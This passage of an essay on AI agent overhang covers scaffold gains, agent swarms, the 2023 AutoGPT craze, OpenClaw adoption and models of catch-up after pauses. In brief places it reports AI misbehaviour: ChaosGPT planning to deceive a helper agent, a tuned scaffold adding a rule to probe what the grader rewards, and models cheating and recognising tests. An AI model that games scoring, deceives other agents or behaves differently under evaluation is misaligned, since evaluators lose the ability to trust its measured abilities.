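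The gain from a scaffold also depends on the kind of task and on the match between scaffold and model. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) describes an experiment that tested three scaffolds with five models on questions for AI assistants, with predictions recorded in advance. On the harder questions, changing the scaffold moved the score of Anthropic's Opus 4.7 by up to 28 points. The prediction that stronger models would depend less on their scaffold was wrong, since the strongest Anthropic model gained most from a structured scaffold. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro got no such benefit from the multi-agent design. So the pattern in GPT-5.4, where the smallest model gained most, does not hold generally.

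Scaffolds can also save money without raising the score. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues compared 18 models on a public leaderboard that records both accuracy and cost. In the most extreme cases, a scaffold made for a particular benchmark matched the accuracy of a general one at about a hundredth of the cost. The cost of running a model of a given ability has been falling roughly tenfold each year, so that saving is equivalent to waiting two years. But the comparison used only one general scaffold, which had its own peculiarities, and some of the specialised ones may work only on the benchmark they were made for.

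Anthropic ran one Claude model in one scaffold on the same command-line tasks with different limits on computing resources. Success rates rose as the limits loosened, mainly because fewer runs crashed. A difference of a few points between two studies may therefore come from their resource limits rather than from the model or the scaffold.

### Scaffolds that improve automatically

METR's engineers looked for better scaffolds by hand, which limited how many ideas they could try. In 2026 several groups had AI systems do the searching instead, without changing the model's weights. In *Self-Harness* (2026), an agent attempts a set of tasks and a program sorts its failures into recurring patterns. The agent's own model then proposes small edits to its instructions, tools or checks. Edits that pass the evaluation are added to the scaffold, and the cycle repeats.

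If tuning the scaffold can improve performance with few resources, that is direct evidence of an overhang, because the model itself hasn't changed. *AutoSaddler* (2026) reports an increase of 5.9 points, to 57.4%, on a benchmark for AI assistants, after the scaffold was tuned in a different simulated environment from the one in the test. The tuning needs hundreds of practice runs but no new training run.

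The gains shrink quickly as the tasks or model differ more from those used for tuning. In *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), four rounds of automatic changes to Claude Code, running the LongCat-2.0 model, raised the average score by 0.12 on the three tasks used for tuning. The score rose by 0.06 on other tasks of the same type, and by 0.03 with GPT-5.5 in place of LongCat. Unrelated tasks showed no clear gain. One of the automatic changes added a rule to work out what the scoring program rewards. In *MemoHarness* (2026), a scaffold tuned on command-line tasks added about 6 points on SWE-Bench Pro and 3 points on a test of general knowledge.

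Some tuned scaffolds raise the score by solving part of the test in code, which is little evidence of unused ability in the model. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), stronger models wrote scaffolds for GPT-5.4-mini, and the best of these scaffolds used regularities in the benchmark to compute answers directly in ordinary code. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) adds that some projects report results on the same benchmark they used to search for a better scaffold. It also cites a comparison in which automatic improvement did not reliably beat running the original agent several times on the same budget.

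Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026) asked in *Elicitation or Expansion?* whether a tuned scaffold lets a model solve new tasks or only makes it succeed more often on tasks it could already solve. On a test of predicting charges in legal cases, tuning raised a small open model's success rate on a single attempt by 25 percentage points. But when given 64 attempts at each task, the original agent solved 53 of the 100 tasks at least once, and the tuned agent solved 56. The tuned small model beat a version six times its size in the plain scaffold by 16 points with one attempt, but trailed it by 4 points with 64.

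When a task involved looking things up, better scaffolds did let a model answer questions it otherwise could not. One question was about the producer of the film *Blow Out*. The original scaffold searched for the question, then ran nearly the same search again, and never found the right page in 128 attempts. The tuned scaffold used the first result to search for the producer by name, found the page 125 times and answered correctly 122 times. On the hardest questions of this type, though, no tuned scaffold made the small model as good as the larger one.

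A gain in reliability may still matter for agents. Suppose a job has twenty steps, every step has to go right, and the agent cannot recover from a mistake. If each step succeeds 90% of the time, the agent finishes about 12% of such jobs. If each step succeeds 98% of the time, it finishes about 67%. A better scaffold could therefore turn a useless agent into a useful one even if the model learned nothing new. This is close to Zvi's point about combining subtasks into larger ones. Real agents can often notice and correct their errors, so the effect is usually smaller.

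### Teams of agents

A scaffold can also run many copies of a model at once. The largest claims about unused ability now come from scaffolds of this kind, and running costs matter most for them. In 2025 Anthropic built a research system in which a lead agent sends other agents to search for information in parallel. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent using multiple AI agents*, the system beat a single agent by 90.2% in Anthropic's own tests. It used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and token use explained about 80% of the differences in performance.

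Researchers at Stanford gave single agents and teams of agents the same amount of compute. The single agent almost always matched or beat the team on two tests of multi-step reasoning, according to The Decoder's *Stanford study reveals when teaming up AI agents is worth the compute*. Teams did better when the researchers had deliberately corrupted the text, and teamwork helped weaker models more than stronger ones.

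*More AI agents isn't always better, new Google and MIT study finds*, from The Decoder, describes a larger study that held prompts, tools and token budgets constant across 180 experiments. Teams of agents improved performance by 81% on financial analysis, where agents could examine sales and market data separately. They reduced it by 39 to 70% on planning tasks in Minecraft, where every action changes the materials available for the next. Once a single agent succeeded about 45% of the time, adding more agents helped little or not at all.

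Agent teams have since grown much larger than those in these studies. In September 2026 Anthropic used dozens of agents and a specialised platform to translate the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that the program Lean can check. The work took 11 days. iXBT's *Anthropic заставила 1000 ИИ-агентов самостоятельно восстановить доказательство теоремы Ферма за 28,7 часа* (2026) describes a second attempt, in which 1,000 agents running on an early version of Claude Fable 5.2 had only standard programming tools and a shared database. The second attempt took 28.7 hours and generated about a third as much text as the first.

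Anthropic did not tell the agents how to organise themselves. Within ten minutes the lead agent had set up database tables for assigning work and sharing notes. One agent had given the hardest part less than a 1% chance of completion, and about 750 helpers divided it into 2,418 smaller problems. The second attempt had a head start of 47 auxiliary results from the first, but it still suggests that a strong enough model can do without an elaborate scaffold, since it can build what it needs.

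Much of this ability is also new. Noam Brown, who works on teams of agents at OpenAI, said in June 2025 that nothing people had tried in this area had worked very well. In interviews covered by Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”*, he explained that OpenAI now trains some models alongside other agents and gives them tools for sending messages. He called the behaviour very difficult to train. This suggests that a better program around the models of 2025 would not have let them do what a thousand agents can do today.

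Although a single agent needs only a simple loop, good design still matters a lot with hundreds of agents, which need a way to avoid undoing one another's work. The software company Cursor asked an old and a new version of its agent team to rebuild the database program SQLite from its manual alone. The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* reports that the old team got stuck in conflicting edits to the same code. The new team separates agents that plan from agents that write code, and it passed every test with each combination of models that Cursor tried.

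### Poor testers or better models?

In autumn 2025, these questions led to a debate on LessWrong. Gabriel Alfour's *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad* (2025) argued that AI companies were moving on to the next model before anyone had understood the current one. People had kept finding new abilities in GPT-3 long after its release, and he expected the same of its successors. Safety rules based on test results could then fail, because a model might already be well past a danger threshold by the time a test showed it had crossed it.

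Alfour was especially critical of evaluators such as METR. He argued that to rule out a dangerous ability, they would have to be better at elicitation than everyone who might work on the model over the next two, five or ten years. Their results would create false confidence if they fell short, but if they succeeded, they would be showing the public how to build stronger agents. Christiano had faced the same choice in 2023 when deciding how much to publish.

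One commenter replied that the overhang had probably shrunk or stayed level since GPT-4. Companies now train models extensively on tasks with checkable answers, which brings out most of the easily reached capability, at least on similar tasks. The commenter thought that spending vast sums on running a model might provide capabilities six to twelve months early, but that this would be too expensive to be practical. Another commenter pointed out that METR's scaffold work in 2024 had achieved much less than OpenAI's post-training, and thought that waiting six months for a better model could well be worth more than having the best scaffold from three years in the future.

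Alfour argued that Cursor and Claude Code were much better at coding mainly because of their scaffolds. A critic doubted this because Claude Opus 4 scored 67% on SWE-bench with only a command line, compared with 74% with a fuller scaffold. Alfour answered that Cursor and Claude Code exist for a reason. A commenter noted that companies advertise SWE-bench scores when they release new models, but not for either of these products. The following February, METR tested Claude Code against a simple loop and found no advantage, which supports the critics.

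Someone in the thread proposed a better test, which is whether the best models from 6, 12 or 18 months earlier could match current ones with the best possible elicitation. SWE-bench results are partial evidence on this. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 63% in its best scaffold, a newer model in a 100-line program reached 65%, and the leading agents of 2025 reached 79%. On software bugs, a very good scaffold was thus worth only about one generation of models. This is consistent with AISI's finding that new models in a minimal loop used to trail the previous generation's best agents.

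Alfour could fairly reply, though he doesn't in the thread, that hardly anyone keeps improving agents for an old model once a better one is available. On this view, 63% is the best that people achieved with Claude 3.5 Sonnet before they lost interest, and nobody knows what five more years of work would have achieved. But agent overhang concerns a *small* further investment, and on that definition the critics have the stronger argument for coding.

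Several commenters conceded that agents in messier settings, such as running a small shop or using a computer through its screen, made mistakes that more work on scaffolds and training could prevent. Anthropic had reached a similar conclusion after Claude ran a shop badly in an experiment. Others replied that using a screen is simply harder than writing code. The commenter who had compared scaffolds with waiting also granted that there might be an overhang in post-training, since models trained to reason at length had revealed one that few people expected.

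Evaluators' working conditions have made Alfour's complaint about them more plausible. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) describes outside testers who sometimes get days rather than weeks with a new model and often share a single, capped connection. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, said that models had also begun to cheat more and to recognise when someone was testing them. A simple loop may be enough to measure what one agent can do with a bug report, but no outside tester with a few days and a capped connection could find out what a thousand agents can do together.

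## How fast agent tools spread in 2023

Premise 2 is that people will build agent tools sooner or later, whatever anyone restricts now. Zvi's evidence was that programmers turned GPT-4 into an agent within about two weeks of its release in spring 2023. How much this proves depends on whether the tools attracted only attention or also regular use and completed work. Starring a program on GitHub bookmarks it publicly and takes one click, while copying and changing it, or using it every week, takes more commitment. AutoGPT attracted enormous attention, many copies and a short burst of use, but it completed hardly any work.

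### Three weeks from GPT-4 to ChaosGPT

Some of the parts existed before GPT-4. LangChain, an open-source library for linking prompts together and connecting a model to tools, dates from October 2022, the month before ChatGPT came out. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. On 30 March Toran Bruce Richards, the Edinburgh developer behind the name Significant Gravitas, uploaded AutoGPT to GitHub, according to Kahn (2023), in *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?*

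At about the same time in Seattle, Nakajima was building a prototype to see whether GPT-4 could run a whole company by itself, after noticing people asking ChatGPT to act as a startup's co-founder. He posted it on Twitter, where a friend named it BabyAGI, after artificial general intelligence. He realised only afterwards that it would work better as an agent for ordinary tasks. Nakajima told Kahn that he was mainly an investor and new to GitHub, and Zvi adds that he had GPT-4 write the code. His original version did not act on its own answers, but other developers, including a team from LangChain, made versions that could act on the internet.

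ChaosGPT appeared within a week of AutoGPT. Its Twitter account first posted on 5 April, according to Know Your Meme. The anonymous user behind it had changed little about AutoGPT except the goals, which included destroying humanity, establishing global dominance and attaining immortality. ChaosGPT ran in AutoGPT's continuous mode, so nobody had to approve its steps.

Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to ‘Destroy Humanity’* (2023) describes the run of the agent, ChaosGPT. It searched Google for the most destructive weapons and found a news article about the Tsar Bomba, a nuclear bomb that the Soviet Union tested in 1961. It then planned to tweet about the bomb to attract followers with similar interests. It started a helper agent to do more research, but the helper replied that it was only interested in peace. ChaosGPT planned to deceive the helper into ignoring its instructions. When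 that failed, it went back to searching Google. Its only effect on the world was two tweets, posted to an account with 19 followers. The video of the run drew more than 119,000 views in a week.

The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI* reports that ChaosGPT ran on the older GPT-3.5 rather than GPT-4. So the forum commenter who felt calmer about GPT-4 after watching ChaosGPT fail was watching a weaker model.

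Three friends released AgentGPT, which ran an agent in a web browser, so people who had never used GitHub could type in a goal and watch the agent work.

### A hundred thousand stars

Changelog Nightly (2023), a daily email about the fastest-growing projects on GitHub, recorded AutoGPT's rise as it happened.

| Date in 2023 | AutoGPT's stars | Gain that day | LangChain's stars |
|---|---|---|---|
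| 2 April | 2,104 | 1,509 | 19,350 |
| 6 April | 13,366 | 2,650 | – |
| 10 April | 22,035 | 2,435 | – |
| 12 April | 35,559 | 6,870 | 25,063 |
| 13 April | 50,278 | 11,969 | – |
| 21 April | 100,000 (Sequoia Capital) | – | 29,626 |

The last figure for AutoGPT, 100,000 stars by 21 April, comes from *Agents on the Brain* by Sequoia Capital, which invests in startups and so had reasons to be excited. Changelog Nightly cannot confirm the date because it left AutoGPT out of its list for that day. *Adoption and Ecosystem Health* (Zhang, Menon and colleagues, 2026) provides a better check. It uses GitHub's own data on 15 agent projects and reports that AutoGPT gained 111,967 stars in April 2023. To reach 100,000 by 21 April, AutoGPT needed about 6,200 stars a day after 13 April, roughly half its gain on the 13th, so Sequoia's date is plausible. If that date is right, AutoGPT gained only about 12,000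 stars in the last nine days of the month, and the rush was already ending.

People can buy GitHub stars, and Zhang and colleagues looked for signs of this. They flagged a star if it met at least two of three conditions: the account that gave it was no more than a week old, the account's profile was empty, and the project received at least 50 stars in the same hour. They flagged 30,655 of the 182,405 stars that AutoGPT had by March 2026, or 16.8%.

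That share is high partly because the method flags stars more readily when a project goes viral. An empty profile was enough for a flag in busy hours, when about 61% of AutoGPT's stars arrived. If somebody had bought stars in bulk during the rush, empty profiles would probably have been more common in those hours than overall. But accounts with empty profiles gave about 28% of all AutoGPT's stars, and the number of flags shows that their share was no higher in busy hours. Most of the attention was probably real, and AutoGPT would still have more stars than any of the other 14 projects if every flagged star were removed.

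The attention was also brief. More than 60% of the GitHub stars AutoGPT had by March 2026 came in April 2023. By November 2026 it was gaining about 198 a week, according to Star History.

### Copies, contributors and users

A fork on GitHub is a copy of a project that another person can change under their own account. According to Trendshift, AutoGPT had about 46,800 forks by November 2026, or one for every four stars. Making a fork is nearly as easy as giving a star, so people may never have changed many of these copies, but they certainly changed some. Camel-AutoGPT, which set two agents to work on a task together, came out on 21 April 2023, and Kahn was already using "AutoGPT" as the name of a category of software.

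Contributing code to the original project takes more effort, and far fewer people did it. Zhang and colleagues counted 1,716 contributors to AutoGPT, or 9.4 for every 1,000 stars, compared with 41.2 for LangChain. They also found that more than 65% of the people who joined AutoGPT in its first 180 days did not return within 90 days of their first contribution. LangChain lost about 55% of its early contributors over a year, so the two projects differed much less in retention than in participation.

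Zhang and colleagues think AutoGPT lost users because it came out before safeguards such as automatic stops for endless loops became standard. It often got stuck in loops, which also used up users' OpenAI credit.

Figures for actual use are scarcer and mostly come from companies. AgentGPT's makers reported more than 500,000 users within weeks of its launch (Shrestha, 2023, *Reworkd Raises $1.25M in Pre-Seed Funding*). A year later, they reported a total of over a million (Shrestha, 2024, *Reworkd Raises Seed Round, Bringing Total Funding to $4M+*). So about half of the people who had tried AgentGPT by July 2024 may have done so in its first few weeks. These totals don't distinguish people who opened the page once from those who came back every day.

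Users who posted about their agents used them to look for sales leads, research products, prepare for podcasts, or write and debug software. They had to pay OpenAI for every step, and an agent in a loop could run up a large bill. AgentGPT's makers talked to more than 20 customers a day and analysed millions of requests. By July 2023 they had concluded that a general-purpose agent "wasn't feasible" with the models of the time and switched to a narrower product that collects data from websites.

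Most people had abandoned AutoGPT and BabyAGI by the end of 2023, according to Understanding AI's *Reinforcement learning, explained with a minimum of math and jargon* (2025).

### What the agents got done

In April 2023, Zvi judged that AutoGPT had accomplished almost nothing. Many people were announcing that the program had blown their minds, but he was struck by how few of them showed results. Most of the successes he found were things that GPT-4 or Microsoft's Bing chatbot could do without it, though perhaps with more prompting from the user.

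He expected this to change fast. He wrote that the program available that April was much worse than what would exist in two weeks, let alone two months, even if the models stayed the same.

*GAIA*, a test published in November 2023, gave less encouraging results. It has 466 questions that people find simple but tedious. One requires calculating a fast-food chain's total food sales, excluding drinks, from a spreadsheet. Level 1 questions take at most about five steps, Level 2 questions take between five and ten steps and need several tools, and Level 3 questions can take any number of steps. The researchers tested GPT-4 alone, GPT-4 inside AutoGPT, and GPT-4 with tools picked by a person for each question.

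*MMAC-Copilot* (2024) lists scores on the roughly 300 questions whose answers are not public, including a score for FRIDAY, a later scaffold that also used GPT-4.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 9.7% | 1.9% | 0% | 4.0% |
| GPT-4 in AutoGPT | 15.1% | 0.6% | 0% | 5.0% |
| GPT-4, a person picking the tools | 30.3% | 9.7% | 0% | 14.6% |
| GPT-4 in FRIDAY (2024) | 40.9% | 20.1% | 6.1% | 24.3% |
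| Humans | 93.9% | 91.8% | 87.3% | 91.0% |

AutoGPT answered only about three more questions out of 300 correctly than the model alone, and it was slow. GPT-4 using tools picked by a person got almost three times as many answers right as AutoGPT did working unsupervised.

FRIDAY's score shows that GPT-4 had abilities that AutoGPT, the most popular scaffold in 2023, didn't use. This fits METR's finding that AutoGPT did worse than a basic loop with the same model. But FRIDAY still failed three in four questions. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), the best agents, running newer models such as Claude Opus 4, answered about 65% of a separate set of 165 GAIA questions.

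Understanding AI gives a plausible reason for the failures. GPT-4 could usually write a sensible list of tasks and sometimes finish a few, but then it would make a small mistake, fail to correct it, and become more confused with each step. One early reviewer complained that BabyAGI kept rewriting its first task and never started the second.

StackBlitz had similar trouble at the start of 2024, when it tried to build a product that writes a complete app from one request. Its chief executive, Eric Simons, said the models' code was not accurate enough. StackBlitz tried again with models released in the middle of that year, and the product, Bolt.new, succeeded.

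Scaffolds were therefore early, cheap and widespread, but capable agents did not arrive until better models did. A ban on scaffolds from April to December 2023 would have prevented many demonstrations but little practical work. The possible benefit of such a ban was therefore small, and it is hard to believe that it would have built up much unused ability in GPT-4, as opposed to the models that came after it.

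### Several inventors, one supplier

The evidence supports Christiano's observation that people developed such tools several times independently, and that the tools caught on before they worked. Richards and Nakajima lived on different continents and started from different ideas. By 2 April Microsoft had its own project on GitHub, JARVIS, which uses a language model to assign tasks to other AI models. In the same weeks, as Zvi describes, researchers at Stanford and Google filled a virtual world with 25 characters, each run by a language model with a memory, a daily plan and a routine for reflecting on past events.

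If Richards had kept AutoGPT to himself, similar tools would have appeared at most a few days later. No one could have identified in advance all the people to persuade to hold back, since they included an investor who did not think of himself as a programmer. This is good evidence against relying on voluntary restraint by individuals.

Agent tools spread quickly in 2023, when almost nothing stood in their way. This is much stronger evidence of how much people wanted them than of what people would have done to get around a limit. The inventors worked independently, but most of their agents relied on costly calls to OpenAI's models, as the venture capitalist Nathan Benaich told Kahn. OpenAI could have refused requests that looked like AutoGPT's standard prompt. Developers would have disguised the prompt, and OpenAI might have tried to detect the disguise. OpenAI let the requests through, so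 nobody knows whether it could have kept blocking them.

OpenAI did impose one mild restriction, though for other reasons, by not yet giving many people access to GPT-4 through its API. Zvi, who was among those without access, noted that AutoGPT also ran on GPT-3.5. People built agents on the weaker model instead, so limited access to GPT-4 left some of them with worse agents but did not stop them from building.

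Premise 2 combines two claims. The first is that people will write scaffolds, and the events of 2023 support it about as strongly as a single year's could. The second is that people will build *capable* agents despite a restriction. The events of 2023 provide little evidence about this, because nobody could build a capable agent then, even without a restriction.

### OpenClaw and Claude Code

By 2026 they could. The nearest parallel to AutoGPT is OpenClaw, the scaffold behind many of the agents on Moltbook. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian developer, created it in November 2025. It connects a language model to messaging apps and can browse the web, run commands and operate other programs through the screen.

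OpenClaw attracted even more attention than AutoGPT. It had passed 247,000 GitHub stars by early March 2026, according to China Innovation Watch's *OpenClaw’s China frenzy* (2026), and 360,000 by April, according to *ASTELD* (2026), which compiles figures from other sources. AutoGPT had about half as many after three years. Zhang and colleagues did not check OpenClaw for suspicious stars.

People have mostly built on OpenClaw by writing "skills", add-ons that teach the agent a particular job. Its public registry held more than 40,000 skills in April. *After the Party* (2026) found that the registry had nearly doubled in 91 days, although downloads were concentrated on a small part of it. The paper also counted commits, or saved changes to OpenClaw's own code, which rose from 2,151 in December 2025 to 16,832 in May 2026 and fell to 7,124 in June. Proposals for new code had peaked in March.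 Excitement had evidently faded somewhat, but there were still more than three times as many commits in June as in December.

The clearest improvement on 2023 is in use. *ASTELD* reports more than 3 million monthly users and 500,000 running copies for OpenClaw, whereas AgentGPT took over a year to reach a million people in total. Nearly 1,000 people, including a retired aviation engineer and a nine-year-old, came to an event in Shenzhen where engineers from Tencent's cloud business installed the program for them. Others paid strangers on shopping sites between 100 and 500 yuan to install it remotely. GitHub stars, however, are still as poor a guide to serious use as they were in 2023. OpenClaw had no customers among the 500 largest American companies, while LangGraph, a tool for building agents from the makers of LangChain, had less than a tenth as many stars but was in use at about 400 companies,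 including Uber and JPMorgan Chase.

It is harder to say how much work OpenClaw completes. It can help companies whose old software doesn't let other programs connect to it, because it clicks buttons on the screen as a person would. Logging in and exporting a report this way takes three to five minutes, while an agent with a direct connection might need five seconds. By April, more than 180 startups had formed around OpenClaw, but together they earned about $320,000 a month, an average of less than $1,800 each.

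Claude Code provides better evidence of completed work, since programmers' commits are public and often include the name of the agent used. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) attributes 886,122 commits to Claude Code up to October 2025, about eight months after Anthropic first released it. That was half of the commits the study could trace to the agents it compared. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) estimates that 15 to 19% of GitHub projects showed traces of coding agents by then. In some of those projects, agents had helped write most of the commits. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) reports that by October 2026 GitHub held about 872,000 public files named CLAUDE.md, in which people write standing instructions for Claude Code.

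A commit can be trivial or wrong, so these counts measure activity more than value. *The Customer Is the Builder* also counted the new packages that programmers publish for others to use. On PyPI, the main public collection of Python packages, the number of new packages grew by an average of 1% a year between December 2022 and January 2025, a period that includes the whole AutoGPT craze. It grew by 23% after coding agents arrived in February 2025. On crates.io, the equivalent for Rust, growth after their arrival was 123%. Spam, changes in the sites' rules and an influx of new programmers could explain part of the rise, and the paper does not claim that agents caused it, though the contrast is consistent with the other evidence about the two periods.

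The two recent cases also differ in who supplies the agent. OpenClaw is free software, and its users run it on more than 350 models. A company that refused its requests today would mostly send those users to a competitor, which would not have happened if OpenAI had refused AutoGPT's requests in April 2023. Anthropic makes both Claude Code and the model it runs on. *Agentic Much?* (2026) tracked 54 coding tools and found that only six had more than 500 projects using them, with Claude and GitHub's Copilot well ahead of OpenAI's Codex. Much of the coding work that researchers can trace to agents therefore comes through a few companies' products, which would be easier to restrict than a program anyone can copy.

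China provides a small test of official discouragement. The industry ministry issued a security warning about OpenClaw when more than 40,000 copies worldwide turned out to be exposed to the internet. At around the same time, five large Chinese cloud companies, including Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu, were competing to offer one-click installation. The ministry did not order anyone to stop, and the companies had a reason to promote OpenClaw because they stood to earn money from the agents people ran on their servers, much as OpenAI had earned money from every step that AutoGPT took.

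## How much of a delay is made up later

The Chinese ministry's warning about OpenClaw did not delay developers. A real ban on building agents would have delayed them, and premise 4 depends on how much of the lost time they could make up once the ban ended. If they made up none, every later agent would arrive late by the length of the ban, and there would be no jump. If they made up all of it within a few months, years of progress would arrive almost at once.

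### Christiano's exchange rate

In 2023, Christiano guessed that for each day by which better agents speed AI up now, about half a day is lost again later, though he considered anything from 0 to 0.9 days plausible. He also guessed that a day when AI systems are already very powerful is worth about two days now.

Christiano wanted to know how much harm faster progress on agents would do, but the same two quantities can also show whether slower progress would help. The formula that follows is not his. Let *c* be the clawback, here the share of a delay that developers later make up, and let *v* be the value of a late day, counted in early days. A restriction that holds agents back by one day gives people one extra early day. Later, as agents catch up, it takes away *c* late days, which are worth *vc* early days. The net gain for each day of delay is therefore

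1 − *vc*

and the restriction helps only if *c* is below 1/*v*.

| Clawback *c* | Value of a late day *v* | Net gain per day of delay | Result of a 100-day delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.6 | Gain of 60 early days |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0 | No gain or loss |
| 0.9 | 2 | −0.8 | Loss of 80 early days |

Christiano's own guesses are exactly at the break-even point, and his range for *c* extends well to either side of it, so we can't tell from them whether a restriction would help. Even with a clawback of 0.9, a 100-day delay gives people ten more days in total. This is a net loss only because the 90 days they lose count double.

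The result is also sensitive to *v*. Christiano expected the value of time for policy work to double several more times as AI improved. If a late day is worth four early ones, a restriction does net harm once the clawback exceeds 0.25. If a late day is worth no more than an early one, the restriction is a net benefit at any clawback below 1.

Clawback varies by type of progress. Christiano pointed out that it must average zero across all types, because speeding everything up by a day brings every later system forward by exactly a day. He put clawback above zero in fields with little investment, since they can expand easily later, and below zero in heavily funded fields. He thought it was above zero for all progress in software and well below zero for progress in chips. On that view, delaying chip production by a day would delay later systems by more than a day.

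By the same logic, the clawback for agents has probably fallen since 2023, when companies spent little on them. Companies now sell agents such as Claude Code and Codex, and a small slowdown in a well-funded field leaves few easy improvements for later. A long ban would leave more, because it would cut spending and make agents a neglected field again. Christiano's estimate was for a change of about a day, and the same share may not apply to two years.

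One researcher who had studied records of progress in AI and other technologies doubted that faster progress later dependably makes up part of a delay. In that data, an unusually large advance did not seem to slow the percentage rate of improvement afterwards, which would imply that almost none of a delay is made up. The researcher still thought Christiano was probably right. The work was unpublished, the dataset was small, and nobody had done careful statistics on it.

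### Full catch-up or the old pace

In an AI Impacts post on overhang, Zach Stein-Perlman described two simple models of what follows a pause in large training runs. In the first, an underlying curve sets what developers could achieve at each date, and they return to that curve once the pause ends. In the second, progress resumes at its old rate, so a two-year pause leaves capabilities permanently two years behind. He thought the truth was somewhere in between but did not know where.

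A fraction *f* can express where. It is 1 for full catch-up and 0 for resumption at the old rate, so it measures the same thing as Christiano's clawback. Suppose a pause lasts *T* years and developers then recover a fraction *f* of the lost progress over *r* years. In those *r* years they make *r* years' worth of ordinary progress and *fT* years' worth of recovered progress. Their speed, compared with normal, is

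(*r* + *fT*)/*r* = 1 + *fT*/*r*

Suppose a two-year pause ends and developers recover half of the lost progress in six months (*T* = 2, *f* = 0.5, *r* = 0.5). They then make a year and a half of progress in those six months, which is three times the normal speed.

In the invented office-task example, agents gained 40 points in the three months after a two-year restriction, compared with 35 points in two years without one. That is about nine times the normal speed, which is what the formula gives when developers recover all the lost progress in three months. The example is therefore close to the worst case. If developers recovered only half of the lost progress over a year, agents would improve at twice the normal speed, which few people would call a jump.

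*f* depends largely on whether effort returns to the level it would have reached without the restriction. Suppose that effort on agents doubles every year, and that agents improve by the same amount each time the total effort spent on them doubles. A ban then stops all work for two years. If the total before the ban is 1, it would have reached 4 after two years and 8 after three without the ban. With the ban, it is still 1 after two years. If effort then returns at once to the level it would have had anyway, people add 4 in the third year, bringing the total to 5. Going from 5 to 8 takes about two-thirds of a doubling, so agents are about eight months behind instead of two years. If effort restarts at the level where it stopped, the total is only 2 after the third year, and agents are still two doublings, or two years, behind.

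| Time since the ban ended | Delay if effort returns to trend | Delay if effort restarts where it stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 months | 24 months |
| 6 months | 13 months | 24 months |
| 1 year | 8 months | 24 months |
| 2 years | 4 months | 24 months |

The two columns reproduce Stein-Perlman's two models. In a field that grows this fast, most of the effort ever spent is recent, so a two-year gap soon matters little if money and people return to the level they would have reached without the ban. Agents in the middle column improve at 2.8 times the normal speed in the first six months after the ban.

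*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses the same kind of equation. In its model, experiments that run on computing power produce better algorithms, and ideas may get harder to find as the easy ones run out. The paper does not cover a temporary ban, but in its calculations the gap between algorithms and the path set by computing power has a half-life of months. This implies a fast catch-up after any pause during which the supply of computing power for experiments keeps growing.

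In their model, slower growth in computing power causes a lasting delay: halving that growth rate also halves the growth rate of agents' time horizon. Using OpenAI's spending projections, they forecast that an agent able to complete month-long tasks half the time will arrive in 2033, rather than in 2029 as the earlier trend would suggest. They tested one part of the model on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. Time horizon rose with training compute at a similar rate in both, which they called consistent with the model but not decisive. The model also assumes that researchers' labour is never the bottleneck, which is doubtful for agent products that people have to fit to each customer.

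Stein-Perlman gave reasons to expect that developers would not fully catch up after a pause. Developers learn by iterating, so a training run of 10²⁸ operations would go better if the same team had done one of 10²⁷ a year earlier. Progress also leads to more progress, because better AI systems bring in revenue, attract researchers, generate useful data and help with research. A pause interrupts this, and effort is then likely to resume below its old trend.

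### What happens to the inputs during a pause

RobertM, a writer on LessWrong, discussed a pause in large training runs in *Against “argument from overhang risk”*, which he wrote in August 2023 and published later. He separated the claim that an overhang makes a pause less helpful than it looks from the claim that it makes a pause harmful. For a pause to do harm, the rebound, a second-order effect, has to outweigh the delay itself, a first-order effect. RobertM thought people should presume that it doesn't until somebody showed them the details.

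In the break-even formula, 1 represents the delay and *vc* the rebound. RobertM's presumption is reasonable when nobody has any idea how large the two are. It is much weaker once people accept that late time is worth two or four times as much as early time, because an ordinary clawback is then enough to cancel the delay. His arguments that the clawback should be small are therefore stronger.

He listed the main inputs to AI progress as hardware, algorithms and supporting infrastructure, such as software for very large training runs and teams of capable people in one place. Demand for nearly all of these would fall during a pause. Chipmakers would invest less in new designs and factories, companies would fund less research, and fewer people would enter the field. He would be much less surprised by a sharp rise afterwards if a pause held back only one input while the rest grew as before.

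Many of the steps also have to happen in order. A team cannot fix the problems of a very large training run before it has tried one, however much money it has. Large parts of an overhang might therefore take nearly as long to work through after a pause as they would have without it.

RobertM's last argument is about how quickly developers would use up the overhang. People who worry about overhangs usually do so because they value time with models that are close to superhuman, and many of them expect that period to last perhaps a couple of years even without a rebound. A rebound would shorten it substantially only if developers used up the overhang in months, or a year at most. The earlier formula partly supports this. Suppose developers later recover half of a two-year pause, and a dangerous stretch of progress that would normally take two years begins when the pause ends. If the recovery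 takes six months, the stretch lasts one year, which is a year shorter than normal. If the recovery takes four years, the stretch lasts about 19 months, which is about five months shorter.

RobertM also argued that the case for overhang assumes people know at what level of capability AI becomes dangerous. If they expect danger at a capability of 10 points and it starts at 7, smooth progress up to that level does not protect them. A pause also helps most if dangerous systems would otherwise have arrived during it.

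A commenter replied with an estimate of how much training runs could grow over a three-year pause. The commenter assumed that Nvidia would release three generations of chips in that time, each four times better than the last, so a given budget would buy 64 times as much computing power. If algorithms improve by at least as much, the effective gain is 4,096-fold. If the largest companies also double their spending limits each year, the first big training run after the pause is about 32,000 times larger than the last one before it.

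The factor of 32,000 is too high to rely on, because the commenter got the fourfold improvement from a single pair of graphics cards and assumed a new generation every year. But the reasoning still works with a much smaller factor. Davidson and colleagues estimated that GPT-4 took only about ten times the training compute of GPT-3.5, so even a factor of 64 would be a very large step for one training run.

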